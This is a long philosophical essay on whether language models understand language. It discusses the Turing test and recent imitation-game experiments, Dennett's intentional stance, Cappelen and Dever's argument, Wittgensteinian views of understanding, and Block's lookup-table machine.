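The imitation game fits the view that a system understands if it responds aptly to a wide and unpredictable range of questions. The case for this view starts from how people judge one another. We decide that a colleague understood "The kettle's on" without examining her brain, because she replies aptly and keeps doing so when the conversation takes an unexpected turn. If that is enough for her, anyone who says it is not enough for a machine needs a reason beyond the fact that it is a machine.

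### Turing's game

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he cannot see, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides voice and appearance, but the interrogator may raise any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the respondent declines, and a sum, which it gets wrong after a thirty-second pause.

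Turing's main argument comes in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answers that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that a machine or another person thinks without being that machine or person. People avoid this problem by keeping to the polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagines an oral examination on a sonnet that the machine has written. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call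 a machine that could sustain such answers an easy contrivance.

Turing offers success in the imitation game only as a sufficient condition for thinking. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play badly because it thinks so differently from a person. He also predicts that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. People often quote this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a separate forecast, not part of the criterion.

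### Recent results

Jones and Bergen (2026) report the best-known recent experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having circulated their first results in 2025. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 126 undergraduates took part in the first experiment and 158 people recruited online in the second. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that one was a machine, and then chose the human. The researchers gave the language models either a basic prompt, stating only that they were taking part in a Turing test, or a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. In a replication, 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA,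 a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

| System | Prompt | Minutes | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 15 | 17% |

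A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so it must have differed from the human participants in some way that interrogators noticed and took for a sign of humanity. Most interrogators made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick the partner who made small typing errors, did not know things, or answered directly without sounding formal.

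Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, since it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training and colloquial Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In each round, judges asked both respondents a question and compared the replies. Games had at least three rounds and about five on average. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, this result is consistent with either a modest ability to tell the model from the human or none at all. But judges were usually wrong when they cited colloquial language as the mark of a human. They did so in 23 exchanges, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

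The result is different when the test is spoken. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the most convincing system for a human only 38% of the time. They correctly identified human speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

### What passing shows

These percentages are hard to read as measurements of understanding. GPT-4.5 scored 73% with the persona prompt and 36% with the basic one, and a change of prompt is very unlikely to have doubled the same network's grasp of English. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. The Finnish experiment is partial evidence against this second point. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt itself, and it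 produced instructions to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists.

Failing an imitation test shows even less about understanding than passing one. In earlier, similar imitation games, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, but nobody would conclude that they did not understand Finnish. A system can also fail because its synthetic voice has an odd rhythm, however much it has understood.

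Still, a pass is evidence of some competence, because the interrogators chose their own questions and the systems that passed had to produce replies that fitted those questions and the conversation so far. ELIZA, which mostly repeats a speaker's words back in altered form, did much worse. Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. Sociologists use these games to find out whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group, which a person can normally do only after long participation in it. A model acquires its competence differently, so a pass may not imply the same things about a model as about a person. In a test among rock climbers, for example, a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

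Turing's imaginary examiner demands much more than most of these interrogators did. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this demanding version of the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He takes a sentence about a city council that refused demonstrators a permit because "they advocated violence". The grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, so a reader needs to know something about councils and demonstrations. If an interrogator can raise any such subject without notice, a few good answers are strong evidence, because the only practical way to prepare for every subject is to be generally competent. Ned Block's lookup machine, which stores replies for every possible conversation, could in principle pass without that competence, but nobody could build it. Dennett insists that the questioning must be unrestricted, and his argument loses its force when interrogators stick to small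 talk.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's theory of belief explains why apt behaviour should count towards understanding. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

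Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. Few people could predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but someone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can often say what it will do when its queen is under attack. For Dennett, this predictive success justifies ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer. Ascribing them to a lectern adds nothing. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would.

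Dennett denies that this makes belief a convenient fiction. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would still miss something real, because they could not see that the broker might have placed the same order for shares by telephone, by letter or with a nod, and that the market would have responded in the same way. In Dennett's view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and there is no further fact about whether it really believes.

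In the kettle example, a tester can apply this by assuming that the chatbot takes the host's remark as an offer, and predicting that it will treat "I've just had one, thanks" as a refusal and "Milk, no sugar" as an acceptance. If such predictions keep coming true, she has reason to keep that assumption. If "it picks the longest option" predicts the outputs better, mistakes included, she should drop the assumption and adopt the design stance.

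### Pragmatic ascription to language models

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply the stance to chatbots. They complain that critics who deny "real" understanding to language models seldom explain what it is. They argue that if it is a mental state hidden behind behaviour, nobody can observe it in other people either, and that we ascribe it to people because doing so is useful. Someone who sees a man running towards a bus stop and supposes that he wants to catch the bus can predict that he will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about his muscles. It is similarly useful for users to say that a chatbot has confused two things, or to ask it how strongly it believes something.

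These ascriptions have to serve the purpose at hand better than the alternatives do. For landing a rover on Mars, a physical model is more useful. Scientists may also ask more of a description than everyday users do, because they want it to fit with other accepted theories, cover a wide range of cases and explain them simply. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that talk of a chatbot's beliefs may not meet these standards, for instance because it fits badly with work on mental states in the brain. They think this would be a good reason for scientists to avoid such talk, but that "it has no real understanding" would not be.

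Their standard is looser than Dennett's in that they count consolation and a sense of relationship among the benefits that can justify ascribing mental states. They mention chatbots that impersonate the dead, though they do not recommend them. A widow may find comfort in the thought that such a chatbot misses her. But if the thought does not help her predict the chatbot's behaviour, Dennett's test gives her no reason to think it true. Unlike comfort, predictive success is at least some evidence about the system.

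In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish takes the stance more sparingly. He suggests treating a chatbot as a player in what he calls the chat game, where the aim is to make suitable conversational moves. On this description, the chatbot may know a lot about which replies suit which remarks. But if it outputs "Tea would be lovely", it is making a good move, not expressing a wish for tea.

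### Cappelen and Dever's argument

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that asserts, believes, desires and plans. They set aside the question of whether it is conscious.

The first premise, which they call the Observation Premise, is that chatbots understand our questions, answer them, make suggestions, tell jokes and correct their mistakes. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. If it names the wrong author for a book and she corrects it, it acknowledges the mistake and revises its answer.

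The second is the Holistic Network Premise, which links these abilities to others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what the words mean and how their meanings combine. Anything that reliably answers varied questions about a subject correctly has knowledge of that subject, and it believes whatever it knows. Answering is a speech act, and therefore an action, and anything that acts has intentions and so has goals. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason. Together, the first premise and these links imply the whole thesis.

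The links in Cappelen and Dever's argument are evidential. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of having beliefs, not that it *constitutes* having them. They can therefore admit that a machine like Block's might converse perfectly without a mind. Similarly, if we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. A critic has to show that chatbots actually converse without minds, not just that a machine could.

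They also consider someone who agrees that a chatbot answered his question about Spain but denies that it knows anything about Spain. They reply that we find out what students know by seeing what they can answer, and that refusing the same inference for a chatbot is special pleading. They add that without knowledge, the chatbot's run of correct answers would look like an unexplained fluke. This last point is too strong, because we can explain a pocket calculator's correct sums by its design without crediting it with knowledge.

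### Whether "it answered my question" is an observation

The Observation Premise combines an intentional description with a thick claim. Saying "it understood my question" commits the speaker to a great deal about other occasions, whereas "it answered my question" commits her to little, as the example of the bored pupil showed. Cappelen and Dever don't specify which features people observe, because one is enough to start the argument.

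They deny that anyone needs a theory of understanding first. A biologist can find frogs before she has a theory of what makes something a frog, and we can learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. For readers who want an argument, they appeal to reliability. They claim that people are excellent at detecting minds and, if pressed for a figure, would say people are right well over 99% of the time. Many people have used chatbots and judged that the chatbots say and believe things. They take this as strong evidence that we should accept unless there is evidence to the contrary.

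Jones and Bergen's results cast doubt on the 99% figure. Cappelen and Dever agree that ELIZA had no beliefs, and say that people soon notice this. Yet interrogators who had fifteen minutes and knew that one of their partners was a machine took ELIZA for the person in 17% of games. Some were presumably guessing, and a forced choice between two strangers is unusual. But we cannot infer from our excellent record with people and refrigerators how well we judge a machine that talks.

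Their other evidence is how people speak. They cite an analysis of more than 600,000 research papers which found that describing technology in human terms was common and becoming more so. They argue that people mean such talk seriously, because they do not take it back. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will explain, if asked, that the ice machine keeps stopping, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the directions.

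But people also stand by "the satnav told me to turn left", and few would infer that the satnav believes anything about the road. Cappelen and Dever therefore face a dilemma. Anyone can see that a chatbot "answers" in the sense in which a calculator answers a sum, but answering in that sense does not imply knowledge or intention. Answering as a colleague does would imply both, but a sceptic denies that the chatbot does this. Widespread usage does not settle the matter either. Turing predicted that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and if the words have acquired a new use, people may be following it without having detected any minds. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends caution with such words for related reasons.

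Cappelen and Dever admit that evidence can be too close to the conclusion it is meant to support. They say that someone who wants to persuade sceptics about the Loch Ness monster should cite reports of sightings, not the sightings themselves. They reply that no starting point will convince everyone, and that theirs consists of reactions that nearly all people without a theory have. This is a fair defence of their starting point. But by their own comparison, they can offer a sceptic only the fact that people *report* being understood, and the sceptic may explain those reports differently.

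Dennett's standard offers a better way out of the dilemma. We can predict what a calculator will do from its design, but nobody can predict a long conversation with a chatbot that way. If we can predict the conversation by treating the chatbot as someone who follows what is said, that gives some support to saying "it answered" in the fuller sense. One exchange about Paris gives no such support, because a table of capitals would produce the same reply.

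### Objections about what models lack

Critics often reply that chatbots lack something necessary for a mind, such as a body, goals, or a connection between their words and the world. Cappelen and Dever call this the Game of Lacks. The critic has to identify the missing feature, show that the mental states in question require it, and show that chatbots lack it. Chatbots never get hungry, for example, but hunger isn't necessary for a mind, because a person with a condition that prevented it would still have one.

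If a critic's requirement looks sound, defenders of the view can also run the argument backwards. Suppose a critic argues that belief requires goals and that chatbots have no goals, so they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever answer that we can tell from talking to chatbots that they have beliefs, so they must have goals. Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether one is more confident that chatbots have beliefs or that they lack goals. The reversed argument is therefore only as strong as the Observation Premise. It also can't be used when chatbots plainly lack something physical, such as a body. In that case, the dispute has to be about whether understanding requires a body.

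Defenders of this view also argue that a chatbot's odd mistakes do not show that it lacks a mind. A child may refuse to answer a question because her imaginary friend told her to, and nobody doubts that she has a mind. This reply works against critics who cite isolated mistakes, but it cannot work against every pattern of failure, because if no failures could count against understanding, it would be hard to see why successes should count in its favour.

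### Conversation and fixed tests

These arguments support conclusions from long and varied conversation much better than conclusions from a fixed set of multiple-choice items. On the kettle item, "it grasps the offer" and "it picks the longest option" may both predict the letter C. In conversation, the tester can follow up a suspicious reply and choose a next question for which the two hypotheses predict different answers. A benchmark designer has to fix the items before seeing where a particular system goes wrong. Cappelen and Dever's link from answers to knowledge requires a *variety* of questions, and they would have Nora talk to Mandarin speakers rather than answer multiple-choice questions.

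Benchmarks can recover part of this advantage. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend giving a model each item several times, paraphrasing it, and recording the model's confidence, because a single output is a poor estimate of an ability. A model that gives a wrong answer with 51% confidence differs from one that gives it with 99%. These measures give the tester more behaviour to predict, though she still cannot follow up on an unexpected reply.

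Conversation has its own weakness, because the result depends on the questioner. The Finnish judges could ask anything, and many relied on colloquial spelling, but questions that drew on what they knew or assumed about language models worked better. A questioner who is testing for understanding does not need to guess who is human. She can check whether each reply makes sense in light of the last, as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet. If she suspects that the chatbot has merely associated "kettle" with "tea", she can tell it that the speaker is an electrician explaining why the lights have just gone out, and ask what "The kettle's on" means now.

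## The view that behaviour counts only in its surroundings

Suppose the chatbot replies that the electrician is naming the likely cause of the fault. By Dennett's standard, this counts in its favour. Philosophers who draw on Wittgenstein mostly agree that understanding is not a process hidden behind such a reply, but they ask what makes a string of words a reply at all. For a person, they point to the surroundings: how she learnt the words, what she needs them for, how other people correct her, and what she does next. They disagree about whether chatbots have anything like these surroundings, and about what follows if they don't.

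### Antagonists and compatibilists

The disagreement is older than chatbots. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts earlier writers into antagonists, who use Wittgenstein's ideas to argue against artificial intelligence, and compatibilists, who think the two fit together. One prominent antagonist, Hubert Dreyfus, argued from 1972 that nobody can program a form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the shared way of living to which a language belongs. Among the compatibilists, Neumayer suggested in 1986 that people who deal with robots may come to include them in their own form of life. Xu argued in 2016 that the criticisms made by another antagonist, Stuart Shanker, apply to older kinds of program but not to neural networks.

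Penco sides with the compatibilists. If understanding a language means mastering a technique, as Wittgenstein sometimes says, it is hard to deny that chatbots have mastered one. But Penco warns that their technique may differ from ours as an aeroplane's way of flying differs from a bird's. Children learn to speak from a small amount of speech, starting with what they see, feel and handle, whereas language models learn from enormous quantities of text that includes technical and literary writing from the start. The models also sort words into patterns that even their programmers cannot grasp in the way people grasp ordinary concepts.

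These differences do not show that a chatbot lacks understanding, just as the differences between aeroplanes and birds do not show that aeroplanes cannot fly. They do make it risky to assume that a score means the same for a chatbot as for a child. Penco also argues that someone who asserts something takes on commitments, so grasping a thought is partly an ethical matter. For example, a host who says the kettle's on has to produce some tea or explain why there isn't any. It is much less clear that a chatbot's output commits it to anything, and this bears more directly on whether the chatbot is replying at all.

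### Producing the usual words

Wittgenstein wrote that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. This can seem to favour language models, since training gives them a detailed grasp of which words occur with which. *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts* (Ground, 2025) cautions that we may need to distinguish "use" from "usage", a point cited in *Alone Together* (Beran, 2026).

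The kettle example shows what the distinction might amount to. From enough transcripts, someone could work out the usage of "The kettle's on", such as that it often follows a guest's arrival and comes before "Lovely, thanks". The host, however, *uses* the sentence to offer tea, which involves a cold guest, tea in the cupboard and a small obligation she now has to meet. A model can also learn how people write about thirst and obligation, but this only adds to what it has learnt about usage.

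Margaret Masterman, one of five students to whom Wittgenstein dictated the *Blue Book*, did not see the two as opposed. In 1955 she founded a research unit in Cambridge that looked for patterns of meaning in the contexts where words occur, and Penco thinks she anticipated recent machine learning. She held that a word's usages in its most frequent contexts together make up its use. If she was right, a model that has learnt all of a word's usages has learnt its use. But she counted kinds of situation among the contexts, and she thought speakers share these because they live in similar ways. People and ants, in her view, could have no common stock of situations, since people sleep and dream and ants do not. Her theory therefore helps the case for language models only if text can stand in for situations that the models have never been in.

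Ferrario (2025), in *The bewitching AI*, looks within the conversation itself for what language models lack. She treats understanding as public, shown in how people communicate. She argues that speakers must not only use words in regular ways but also keep their reference points constant by agreeing in their definitions and judgements. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her kettle broke this morning, and ten minutes later the chatbot suggests that she boil water in it. Each sentence may sound natural, but the two are no longer talking about the same kettle. Ferrario claims that language models lack the constancy to track negations and contradictions through a dialogue.

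She calls this appearance of understanding a bewitchment. Models follow statistical patterns, while people follow familiar conversational routines without thinking and, in stereotyped situations, assume understanding until something proves otherwise. Models that imitate stereotyped exchanges better will therefore only deepen the illusion. This would help to explain why small talk is such a weak test. But her claim about constancy is empirical, so testers have to check it again on each new model. If a chatbot did keep track of everything its user had denied or withdrawn, through long and unfamiliar conversations, it would be hard to call its understanding an illusion on a public view of understanding.

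According to Beran, Williams argues in a 2025 paper on grieving for a chatbot that relating to a chatbot as a person is only a derivative, "parasitic" case of what Wittgenstein called an attitude towards a soul. It depends on the ordinary case, as children's talk of their dolls' pain does. A user may sincerely grieve for a chatbot in ways he learnt from losing people. In *Ailments of the Soul*, Beran takes Wittgenstein's remark about this attitude to be mainly about how human relationships are structured, and only secondarily about how people know one another's minds. On that reading, Williams's argument is a reason not to treat users' attachment as evidence that the chatbot understands, but it does not settle whether it does.

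If these writers are right, a letter that counts as an answer in an examination may merely match the key in a benchmark. When a pupil circles C, his teacher can ask why he chose it, and he has to defend the choice or give it up. He has also been offered tea before and will be again. The examination doesn't need to record any of this, because it is already part of his life outside the examination. In a benchmark run, a program feeds in the item, compares one character with the key and moves on. If nothing else connects the chatbot's C with offers, corrections or consequences, the letter matches the key without answering the question. A tester who wants more than a match could follow up with the electrician and see whether the chatbot withdraws C and keeps to the correction for the rest of the conversation.

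### Two conditions that a machine could meet

Gubelmann (2023), in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, requires much less for understanding. He treats understanding a language as an ability and sets two conditions for having it.

The first, which he takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is success at or near the human level on genuinely linguistic tasks. A task is genuinely linguistic if nobody can say what counts as success without referring to language. Translating a sentence correctly qualifies, but an ape pressing a button marked "banana" to get a banana does not, because success is just getting the fruit.

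The second condition is flexibility. The system must cope with new inputs and, after a little training, with new tasks. Gubelmann says that a program would not understand Chinese if it translated perfectly from Chinese into English but produced gibberish in the other direction and could not answer simple questions about a Chinese text. He compares this with Wittgenstein's reading lessons, where the teacher has to make sure that the pupil has not learnt the text by heart.

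Gubelmann's evidence dates from December 2022 and mostly concerns BERT, a network that Google researchers had introduced a few years earlier. Models derived from BERT scored 91.3 on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, against 87.1 for people. After BERT's general training, preparing it for a question-answering test took half an hour on one processor, about a three-thousandth of the computation used in the general training. But when a researcher gave BERT the sentences "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …" to complete, it predicted almost the same words for both. Gubelmann concluded that models did not yet understand language, because nobody who understands it would make such mistakes, but that similar models probably would understand it in future.

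On this account, benchmark scores are evidence of understanding if the tasks are varied and someone also examines the mistakes. Gubelmann's particular reservations, about negation and about BERT's need for retraining between tasks, are now dated. A present-day chatbot can translate, joke and argue in one conversation without retraining. Anyone who accepts his conditions must now either find other mistakes that no competent speaker would make or grant that some chatbots understand.

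A spelling checker also meets the first condition, however, since nobody can define its task without referring to language. It spells better than most people, but it does not understand English. The argument therefore depends mainly on flexibility. Taylor wrote of cases where *we are trying* to describe something correctly, and a critic can ask whether a chatbot tries to get anything right or only produces outputs that people can assess as right. Gubelmann also argues that networks register how people use words, because they represent words as lists of numbers that reflect meaning. If one subtracts the numbers for "male" from those for "king" and adds those for "female", the nearest word is "queen". Ground's caution applies here, since the numbers may reflect only usage.

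Gubelmann agrees that programs have no needs or desires and cannot decide to disobey their makers, but he denies that understanding language requires any of this. If a visitor tells a dog to get its favourite toy and it fetches its ball, we naturally say that it understood, without crediting it with the full range of human beliefs and desires. The example shows that understanding does not require that full range. But the dog presumably wants the ball, so the example does not show that a system with no desires at all could understand.

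### The use of the word

A third group thinks the dispute is largely about when to apply a word. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) says that his earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and that he was making no claim about what machines ultimately are. He rejects some readers' interpretation that chatbots cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. In his view, the word's original use is for someone who finds something out by engaging with the world and then changes what she says and does. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, but a chatbot confined to text cannot.

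Shanahan accepts saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper", but holds that "thinks" does not apply to such a chatbot in its full sense. He thinks it applies least well to the bare network, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. The word needs fewer caveats as developers add cameras, web searches or a robot body. If the same is true of "understands", the kettle item tests a system in conditions far from those in which we ordinarily use the word, because choosing C requires no contact with a kettle or a guest. But a person on the telephone cannot look into the pot either, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs. What matters must therefore be whether she finds things out when she can, and no single exchange of text can show whether a person or a chatbot does this.

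In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) calls understanding a travelling concept, meaning that the word's content changes somewhat as people apply it in different settings. Understanding calculus well means something different for a schoolchild than for an engineer. But understanding nearly always involves being able to do something. For example, someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, but cannot find either on a map, does not know where Amsterdam is.

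Multiple-choice questions and paraphrasing exercises seem to test purely verbal abilities, but Stokhof therefore argues that testers use them as proxies for other abilities. They work with people because people normally acquire verbal and practical abilities together. As with the bar examination, we can't assume this of a chatbot. A chatbot that can only produce text lacks some of what C indicates in a person. Stokhof says that if we still call what it does "understanding language", we are forking the concept by using one term for two different things.

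Stokhof also thinks that understanding language requires accountability. A speaker must be willing and able to justify what she says and to respond to criticism, even if she is not truthful or sincere. Stokhof finds it unclear whether chatbots meet this standard. Testers can examine part of it by objecting to both correct and wrong answers. A chatbot is not accountable for its answers if it gives way to every objection, or if it defends answer C or answer D equally well, depending on which one the tester says it chose.

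Stokhof adds that equal performance does not make two things participants in the same practice. A cheetah runs faster than any sprinter, but athletes do not regard it as a competitor. Similarly, a leaderboard that places a human score between those of two models may be a useful comparison of performance, but it does not show that the people and the models were doing the same thing. He thinks a machine can count as a participant only if the practice matters to ordinary human life and the machine is unpredictable in ways people can make sense of, as when a conversation partner brings up a new but related subject. A calculator fails the second condition because it is predictable, and a random-number generator fails it because people cannot make sense of its unpredictability.

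Beran reaches a similar view from his own experience. He asked ChatGPT for songs with "melancholic euphoria", a phrase he had coined for a quality in the music of bands such as Stereolab. It replied with words like "dreamy" and "ethereal" and recommended songs that mostly seemed to miss the point. He admits that his friends might do no better. But if a friend suggests an obviously wrong song, he can laugh and enjoy the mistake as part of the fun. If the chatbot suggests the same song, he finds it tedious and stops trying. He considers the friend's suggestion a silly tip, but says that the same words from a chatbot "remain in a vacuum".

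Beran attributes the difference to trust. Following the philosopher Olli Lagerspetz, he treats trust as a feature of how people relate to one another rather than a feeling. It lets friends keep talking before either quite knows what they are talking about. Beran says that people do not yet have the concepts and imagination to relate to chatbots in this way, but that they might build such trust in time. He does not conclude that chatbots lack minds.

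This is one listener's experience, and it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from his attitude and how much from the chatbot. Suppose someone had secretly sent him the chatbot's suggestion from a friend's account. He would have laughed at what he took to be his friend's silly tip, and later discovered that his friend hadn't made it. His attitude alone could not have made the message his friend's joke, so the relevant surroundings must include facts about who or what produced the words.

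He also cites Pelland and colleagues, who argue that nobody can interpret language models' mistakes as systematic, because people and models lack shared ground. A teacher who sees that a pupil chose D, "the guest should switch the kettle off", can guess that he took the remark as a request, and can correct him. A chatbot that chooses D loses the same point on a benchmark whether or not it misunderstood the remark in this way. However, a tester can find out whether a chatbot's mistakes form a pattern and whether an explanation removes them, so their claim needs checking against particular systems.

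### Whether the surroundings are simply human ones

A critic may object that an upbringing, bodily needs and a life shared with friends are just features of human beings. If answering requires them, machines fail by definition, and the view is only a preference for our own kind. Gubelmann gives this objection some support by conceding that most Wittgenstein scholars may reject his account, because they think understanding involves a kind of normativity that, in practice, applies only to humans.

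Some people argue that we cannot say machines think, because Wittgenstein remarked that we say this only of human beings and what is like them, and machines are not sufficiently like humans. According to Penco, Casey pointed out in 1988 that this argument excludes future machines only if they can never be sufficiently like us, which nobody can know in advance. The argument therefore depends partly on what machines turn out to be like, and on how much likeness is sufficient.

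Defenders of the view can then ask what each of the proposed surroundings contributes. Being open to correction clearly matters, because without it there would be no difference between answering wrongly and making a noise. A childhood seems to matter mainly because it makes people open to correction, and a machine might become so in another way. Some surroundings can also exist in a very small world. Penco compares an early program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd with Wittgenstein's example of builders who speak a simple language at work. Winograd's program moved simulated blocks when a user typed an order, so the word "block" had a very limited use there.

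Stokhof would resist separating the human features so neatly from their function. He thinks our bodies and needs shape which activities have a point for us, and therefore shape our concepts. But he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not combine speech with other kinds of action, and leaves open whether that would undo the fork. Gubelmann adds that even people do not need a full adult life to count as understanding language, since we say small children understand it although they often miss irony and cannot judge whether an inference is valid. The objection therefore works against anyone who lists human traits without saying what they contribute, but not against the view itself.

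### Doubtful cases

The view also seems to give no procedure for deciding doubtful cases. If a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot understands patients' messages, it won't help much to say that this depends on the surroundings without saying which surroundings or how much of them. Stokhof accepts that no fixed meaning of "understanding" settles the matter for new systems. He says that if a system fits into our practices, we will accept it, and the concept will shift somewhat towards it. A critic will reply that this makes truth depend on popularity. Ferrario's account strengthens this worry, because people under an illusion might also accept chatbots into their practices.

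A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that teachers also have no such procedure for judging whether a pupil has mastered a series. But teachers can rely on a wide agreement about ordinary pupils that doesn't exist for chatbots.

The hospital would do better to divide its question into narrower ones. It can investigate whether the chatbot notices when a patient takes back a symptom, whether it asks what she meant when her message is ambiguous, whether it keeps to a correction for the rest of the exchange, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The results would give the hospital better grounds for accepting or rejecting the chatbot than the general popularity of chatbots.

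Two people might agree about every result and still disagree about whether to say that the chatbot understands. Shanahan and Stokhof would see this as a disagreement about how to use a word. The choice still matters, because a nurse who hears that the chatbot understands her patients will probably check its replies less often.

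## The view that no behaviour is enough

Some philosophers think that even perfect results on every possible behavioural test would not show that a language model understands, because a machine could in principle produce those results without understanding anything. They disagree about why such a machine would not understand. It might work in the wrong way, have no connection with the things its words are about, intend nothing by its output, or have no conscious experience.

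### A machine that stores every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He starts with all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. He imagines a huge team of programmers who pick out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and record these conversations on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask each time what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

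When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When she replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would pass any hour-long test this way, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

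The argument's premises are that the machine can reply sensibly to anything and that it has no intelligence. If both are true, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Block supports the second premise with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own intelligence.

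Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking it up, disqualify it from being intelligent. He allows that a machine could think. If programmers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own. He also allows that a thinker could work differently from people. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently.

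The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputes the second premise in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He argues that the table need not come from programmers. If scientists had a working computational model of a human mind, they could in principle use automatic rules to convert it into a table so that it runs faster. He thinks we should then grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program. A follower of Block can answer that any thinking happened when the table was produced, and that the table only stores the results. Still, McDermott's example shows that the verdict on the machine is less obvious than it looks if we consider the whole table and not just the simple program that searches it.

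### How large the store would be

Block reports an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

Block also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the number of possible conversations depends only on her 50 sentences. That still makes (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. After six of her sentences there are already 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

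Block replies that his argument doesn't need a machine that anyone could build. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample can refute it. A tester, though, wants to know about the machine in front of her. McDermott quotes the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who make this point in Turing's defence. On their reading, Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his game would think, so a machine that couldn't be built is no objection.

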